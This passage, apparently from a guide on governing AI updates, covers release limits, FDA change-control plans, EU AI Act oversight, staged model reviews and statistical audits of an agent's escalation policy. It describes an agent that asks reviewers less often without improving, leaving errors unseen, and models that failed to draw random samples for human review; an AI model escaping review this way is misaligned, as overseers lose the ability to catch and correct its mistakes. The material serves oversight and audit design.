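A release also needs limits on measures the agent isn't trying to improve. The complaint company might require that the catch rate for urgent complaints falls by no more than one point, that the classifier answers within half a second, and that it marks no more than 15 per cent of complaints as urgent. Someone has to set these limits before the test, because a good main score makes it tempting to excuse a bad result on another measure.

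Adding such limits doesn't make it easier for a bad model to pass, because the model has to meet all of them, but it does increase the number of false alarms. If ten independent measures each have a 5 per cent chance of failing a harmless model, the model will fail at least one of them about 40 per cent of the time. When a model fails a measure, the agent should therefore stop the release and either repeat that measurement on new data or show the result to a person, instead of discarding the model.

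Testing whether a retrained model stays within a limit on harm also requires enough data. A test with 40 urgent complaints might find no statistically significant fall in the catch rate even if the true fall were several percentage points. To show that the catch rate hasn't fallen by more than the agreed limit, the agent has to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the old and new models and check that even the largest fall in that interval is within the limit.

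### Authorising changes in advance

Medical regulators face the same choice between reviewing each update and setting rules for updates beforehand. In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get specified changes authorised along with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

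- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it may happen and whether software will make it automatically.
- The modification protocol covers data, retraining, testing and the release of updates. It includes the triggers for retraining and the results a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

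The FDA recommends that a maker's plan for changing a device cover a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patients may qualify, but the device must keep its intended use. The maker has to keep test data away from the people and programs that train the model. If a new version fails its tests because of the planned change, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application, and departing from the plan can make the product illegal to sell.

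The maker also has to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. Without the comparison with the original, quality could decline a little with each update. If the complaint company let the share of urgent complaints caught fall by one percentage point with each retraining, five retrainings could lower it by five points without breaking any limit.

IMVARIA followed such a plan in developing the second version of Fibresolve, its program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from chest scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update. The original version used only the scan. The second adds a model that also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and the system uses the original version when any of these is missing.

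The plan required that the new version be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original at detecting the disease or at ruling it out. On scans from 300 patients, the new version detected 37 of 83 cases, compared with 34 for the original. It correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217 patients, compared with 188 for the original. The 95 per cent interval for the change in detection ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so even its lower end was well within the limit.

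This shows that the update probably did no serious harm, but not that it helped. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients. The reported figures imply that the new one was correct on eight of them, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The limit was also generous, since 10 percentage points is about eight of the 83 patients with the disease.

The maker tested the retrained model on the same 300 patients it had used to test the original. Reusing them once is a small problem, especially since neither version trained on them, but a third or fourth version could gradually become tailored to that group. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a new independent validation. They also compared many subgroups without correcting for the number of comparisons, and rightly treat those results only as a check for large inconsistencies.

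### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, though it requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications.

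These duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring and essential services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a date of August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The high-risk list could cover a program that sets priorities for emergency calls but may not cover one that only sorts complaints.

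*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, unless the provider specified the change in the original assessment. This exception resembles the FDA's plans, but the Act doesn't define how precisely the provider must describe the permitted changes.

### Approving a range or reviewing each update

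Advance approval prevents people from loosening the criteria after seeing a promising result, and it makes useful updates cheaper. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessing each change often leads manufacturers to sell models that never change. Refusing or delaying an update also has risks, because an unchanged model can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. *AEGIS* notes that this gradual decline isn't a reportable event under the FDA's system.

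The main weakness of approving updates in advance through a plan is that the plan covers only changes someone foresaw. A reviewer who looks at each update may notice an unexpected problem, such as a sudden loss of accuracy on complaints written in Polish, but a program checks only the measures in the plan. A badly chosen limit also lets the same fault through every time. These are reasons to keep the permitted range of changes narrow and to have people re-examine the plan regularly.

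Whether a person should approve each retrained model depends largely on how often the company updates it. A reviewer with several updates a day will probably start approving them by habit, so limits enforced by software are likely to be a better safeguard. The complaint company retrains about five times a year, and an hour of the manager's time for each release would be a small burden compared with a missed gas leak. The company should set the limits in advance and have her approve each release that meets them.

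If the company later retrains the model every week, the manager could let the agent release a new version without asking her, provided that only the training labels have changed and the model passes every test. The definition of "urgent", the data source and the limits would have to stay the same. She should still approve any other change herself, and the permission should expire after, say, six months unless she renews it.

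### When running the model is itself a risk

The release sequence depends on silent runs being harmless. They are harmless for a classifier whose answers go into a log, but an agent that can use computers may do damage while its developers are still testing it. Restoring an older version wouldn't undo that damage, so the reviews have to start before the model reaches customers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. Treating staff use as a separate stage makes sense because employees may give a model access to the company's own code and systems.

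Passing tests isn't enough to justify deploying a model. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited use by staff had exposed new failures in a model designed for long tasks, which the existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions. Limited staff use needs its own review because it can reveal problems before release but still exposes the company to them.

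More dangerous models should get more review. OpenAI's Amelia Glaese says in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that development requirements vary with the level of risk. Reviewers also need the power to hold a model back. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

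## Checking that the escalation policy works

The complaints manager sees every question the agent asks her, but none of the decisions it makes without asking. If it stops asking about something it often gets wrong, she gets fewer messages and the policy seems to be working. The company can find these mistakes only by checking some of the decisions that never reached a person.

### Auditing decisions nobody reviewed

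The complaint agent makes thousands of small decisions about its data, such as whether two complaints are duplicates or which region one came from. Suppose it makes 10,000 of these in three months and escalates 500. It records its own answer before each reviewer replies, and the replies show that it would have been wrong on 200. Staff then check a random sample of 500 of the other 9,500 decisions and find 5 errors, or 1 per cent, which implies about 95 errors among the 9,500.

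| | Agent wrong | Agent right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Not escalated (estimated) | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |

Escalation precision is the share of escalated decisions on which the agent would have been wrong, here 200 of 500, or 40 per cent. Escalation recall is the share of the agent's errors that it escalated, here 200 of about 295, or 68 per cent. (Ask-F1 combines the same two measures for questions.)

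High precision can hide very low recall. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an agent that judged 60 cases and got 21 wrong. An escalation rule sent two of the cases to a person, and the agent had got both wrong, so the rule's precision was 100 per cent and its recall about 10 per cent. The researchers also wrote the rule after looking at those 60 cases, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

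People can't estimate the policy's recall by reviewing only the escalated cases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from the selected cases alone put no useful limit on what the selection missed. Estimating recall therefore also requires reviewing a sample of the cases that weren't escalated.

Five errors are too few for a precise estimate. The true error rate among the 9,500 decisions could be from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent, so the agent may have missed between 31 and 220 errors. Its recall may therefore be from 48 to 87 per cent. If staff checked 2,000 decisions and found the same error rate, the recall range would narrow to roughly 58 to 78 per cent. At five minutes a decision and $60 an hour, that audit would cost $10,000 instead of $2,500.

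If a mistake costs $50 on average and a review costs $5, the smaller audit is still enough to conclude that the 500 escalations were worth making. They cost $2,500 and prevented $10,000 of mistakes, however many errors the agent missed. The missed errors cost between about $1,500 and $11,000, which is how much a better policy could save.

Ordinary code should draw the random sample of requests for human review. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four models to pick about 1 per cent of requests at random for such review. One model chose predictably from the requests' ID numbers, and the other three picked almost none.

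The company should also decide beforehand exactly what it is testing. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, require a claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and the rule for reaching a verdict. "The agent asks when it should" does not meet these requirements. "Under version 4 of the policy, the agent was wrong on fewer than 3 per cent of the decisions it made alone from July to September" comes much closer, but the company would still need to state which records it will use and how it will judge them.

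### When an audit finds nothing

As with the machine's confident labels, the error rate could still be near 1 per cent even if a sample of 300 contains no errors. Here, that would mean about 95 errors among the 9,500. This follows from the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in $n$ cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons use this rule for complications they have not yet seen.

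A smaller audit is more likely to find no errors, but it gives weaker evidence that the policy works. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, an auditor who checks 50 decisions has a 60 per cent chance of finding no errors and reporting a recall of 100 per cent. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 570 missed errors, which means recall could be as low as 26 per cent. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) points out that people who evaluate their own work by the single best estimate have an incentive to keep the sample small. The company can remove that incentive by judging the policy on the lower end of the range.

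### Rare and severe errors

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the number of decisions an auditor has to check grows roughly in proportion to $N_0/m$, where $N_0$ is the number of unreviewed decisions and $m$ is the number of missed errors to rule out. To be 95 per cent sure that the agent missed fewer than ten errors, staff would have to check about 2,500 of the 9,500 unreviewed decisions and find no errors. To rule out even one missed error with the same confidence, they would have to check 9,025.

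A single error can matter a great deal. If the agent treats a report of a gas leak as a duplicate of an old billing query, nobody will read the report. If it has made this mistake twice, a random sample of 500 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including either case.

Weighted sampling checks risky decisions at a higher rate. The company might find that 500 of the 9,500 decisions involve a complaint that mentions smells, smoke or water. If staff check 250 of these and find 30 errors, each error counts as two. If they also check 250 of the other 9,000 and find one error, it counts as 36. The estimated total is 60 + 36 = 96, close to the first audit's figure, but staff have found 31 actual errors instead of 5. Without the weights, they would estimate nearly 600. The total is still uncertain because a single error accounts for 36 of the 96. The company can check every one of the few decisions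 that could hide a gas leak.

Planted tests cover errors too rare to find by sampling. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends mixing made-up failures, known bad outputs and replayed near misses into the approvals that reviewers see, then measuring how many they catch. The complaint company can use the same cases to test the agent. Suppose it plants 40 pairs of similar complaints in which only one mentions gas. If the agent escalates 34 pairs and the reviewers get 30 of those right, the policy handles 75 per cent correctly. The company can start by improving the agent, which caused six of the ten failures, while the reviewers caused four.

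Planted cases can be used to measure how well the policy handles severe errors, but not how often those errors occur. They can also be too easy, as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers may have been. Cases based on past incidents are better than invented ones. Software has to remove each planted case before it affects a customer or the training data.

### Reviewers' time is part of the policy

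*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an escalation percentage becomes an operating policy only when someone works out how many cases people will receive. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions, a 5 per cent rate means 500 cases. One reviewer can review them in three months but not in a day.

Queues grow long before reviewers run out of time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait. Adding the review itself gives the average time to clear a case:

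$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+s^2}{2}\cdot m + m$$

Here $m$ is the average length of a review, $\rho$ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up, and $s$ is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. In the simplest model, cases arrive at random and $s$ is 1. For a reviewer who handles 12 cases an hour, so that $m$ is five minutes, the results are:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time in use | Average time to clear a case |
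|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 9 to 11 arrivals an hour triples the time it takes to clear a case. Uneven review times also increase it. If about nine reviews in ten take two minutes and the rest take half an hour, the average review still takes about five minutes, but clearing a case at 9 arrivals an hour takes about 35 minutes instead of 20.

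*SARC* (2026), which proposes a design for governing AI agents, concludes that a company can't set its escalation rule separately from its staffing. A review is useless once the action can't be undone, so the design treats an action as refused when no reviewer can answer in time. Average review times can hide late reviews. Suppose a company can undo a wrongly closed complaint for only 30 minutes. When 9 cases arrive an hour, the average review time is well within that limit, but in the simplest queueing model about 22 per cent of cases still take longer, and the share rises to 61 per cent when 11 arrive an hour.

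A second reviewer would cut the average at 11 arrivals an hour from 60 minutes to just over 6. Both reviewers would be free about half the time and could use it for audits and labelling. If the company can't afford a second reviewer, it can let the agent decide the two cases an hour that the agent is most likely to get right, which brings the average back to 20 minutes.

Long queues may also make the reviews worse. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the sensible response to a backlog is to check fewer outputs and spend less time on each, so more errors get through and some return as extra work. If 10 new cases arrive each hour and one review in ten leads to another, the reviewer receives about 11.1 cases an hour. Each then takes about 68 minutes to clear, compared with 30 without the repeats. The link between backlogs and worse reviews comes from a model rather than observations of real reviewers,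 but it fits the evidence that tired people approve more.

### Asking less when the queue is long

The delay a review causes therefore depends on how many cases are already waiting. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social networks. It cites figures for Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Fixed thresholds work badly there because the numbers of doubtful posts and available reviewers change through the day. The paper's method sends a post to a person only if the expected harm from an automatic decision exceeds the delay that another review would cause, which it estimates from the number of similar posts waiting. In simulations, it clearly beat methods that ignored the queue.

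*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold with the same form as the basic cost rule, but the penalty for a review includes the delay it causes for later cases. In the paper's main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a review, so the threshold would be 0.75 without a queue. When delay is also penalized, the formula gives a threshold of at most 0.69, which falls as cases pile up.

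They also point out that the system learns whether the model was right only when it sends a case to an expert. If it overestimates the model's accuracy on some kind of case, it stops sending those cases and never gets the answers that would correct it. They therefore assume low accuracy until enough reviews show otherwise. On medical questions, where the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, trusting that confidence led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best method. The difference was much smaller on mathematics questions, where confidence was more informative. The experiments assume that experts are always right. At the complaint company, the random audit can correct the same kind of overestimate because it keeps producing answers for cases the agent no longer escalates.

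A company with several reviewers also has to decide who gets which case. Sending every case to the best reviewer would overload that person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that estimates each reviewer's chance of being right on each case, then assigns all the cases together within each person's limit. In fraud-detection tests with teams of nine analysts, this reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 per cent. The analysts were simulated, so real teams might gain more or less.

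### Raising and lowering autonomy

The company can try out a new escalation policy in a silent run, as it does a new classifier. Testing a looser policy this way takes little extra reviewing because people have already reviewed the cases it would stop escalating. Suppose it would leave 200 of the 500 escalated decisions to the agent, all of them about possible duplicates, and the reviewers' answers show that the agent would have been wrong on 10. Precision would rise from 40 to 63 per cent and recall would fall from 68 to 64 per cent, but these figures don't show whether the change is worthwhile without the costs. The change would save $1,000 in reviews and add $500 in mistakes, so it is worth making.

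Testing a stricter policy requires new reviews, because nobody has checked the extra cases it would escalate. Suppose it would escalate another 300 decisions about regions, and staff find that the agent got 45 of them wrong. Reviewing 300 such cases costs $1,500 and prevents $2,250 of mistakes. Precision would fall to 31 per cent, but the company would still save $750 overall.

A review costs $5 and a mistake costs $50, so reviewing saves money when the agent is wrong more than 10 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval for the agent's error rate is 2 to 9 per cent for the duplicates and 11 to 20 per cent for the regions. Neither interval includes 10 per cent, so both results are clear enough to act on.

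The company should change one class of decision at a time. If it gave the agent more freedom on duplicates and regions in the same week and errors rose, it would need another audit to find out which change caused them. It can begin with a tenth of the duplicate decisions, audit those more heavily than usual and then extend the change. Lowering autonomy should take less evidence than raising it. One missed gas leak is reason enough to send every similar decision to a person while someone investigates, since being too cautious usually means a few days of extra reviews.

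An escalation policy that works with one language model may fail with another, because models differ in how confident they need to be before they act alone. After each model update, the agent should answer the planted cases again, along with the 1,000 decisions that people have already checked. The company should then compare the agent's answers with the reviewers' separately for each level of risk, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends. It should repeat the comparison after major changes to the agent's tools or workload. Until the new model passes, a person should review the kinds of decision in which a mistake would do the most harm.

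### Signs that a policy is failing

Audits happen only occasionally, so the company also needs figures it can watch every week. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long cases have been in the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each case, how often reviewers overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations fall but the agent's error rate stays the same | The agent asks less without having improved | Missed errors in a fresh audit |
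| Reviewers approve nearly everything | They have stopped reading, or the agent asks about easy cases | Planted cases, and a second opinion on a sample |
| The agent keeps asking the same question | Nobody recorded the answer, or the agent can't find it | The written rules the agent reads |
| Reviews get quicker as the queue grows | Reviewers are checking less | Planted errors caught in busy and quiet hours |

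A fall in escalations is an improvement only if the agent is also making fewer errors. Suppose escalations drop from 500 to 200 while the agent's own answers are still wrong on 295 of 10,000 decisions. Even if every escalation concerned an error, the agent would fail to escalate 95 errors. At a precision of 60 per cent, it would fail to escalate 175, and recall would be 41 per cent.

If the agent escalates 500 cases and is wrong on 200 of them, careful reviewers should approve about 60 per cent of its answers. If they approve 97 per cent, they have let through at least 185 of the 200 errors. Careless approvals also distort the audit, because they make the agent's wrong answers look right and so lower the measured precision of its escalations. A second person should therefore check some of the escalated cases without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

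### Whether people and AI do better together

An escalation policy is based on the assumption that involving a person improves the decision. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that assumption on 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' $g$, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone ($g$ = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07).

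The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better alone, the combination beat both ($g$ = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's ($g$ = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns with the same design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
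| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People and AI working together did worse on decisions than whichever of them was better alone ($g$ = −0.27). They did better on creating content ($g$ = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. A follow-up by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g$ = −0.35, from the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

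AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the follow-up. A second model audited the numbers from 30 papers and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. By the rule of three, the numbers from nearly one paper in ten could still include such a mistake.

These findings are weaker evidence against escalation than they seem. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision on every case after seeing the AI's output. Escalation instead divides the cases between people and the agent. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, though that comparison was exploratory. At the complaint company, the agent is right on only 60 per cent of the cases it escalates, so a reviewer is probably better at those. But the agent is right on about 99 per cent of the other 9,500 cases. A reviewer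 who was right on 95 per cent of them would make 475 errors, compared with the agent's 95.

Reviewers may also do better if they find out how their decisions turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only 10 gave people such feedback. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g$ = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback they did better ($g$ = 0.30), but that estimate rests on 24 comparisons and could be due to chance. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Feedback is easy enough to try anyway, since the complaint company already knows the right answer to every planted case and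 can show it to the reviewer straight after the decision.
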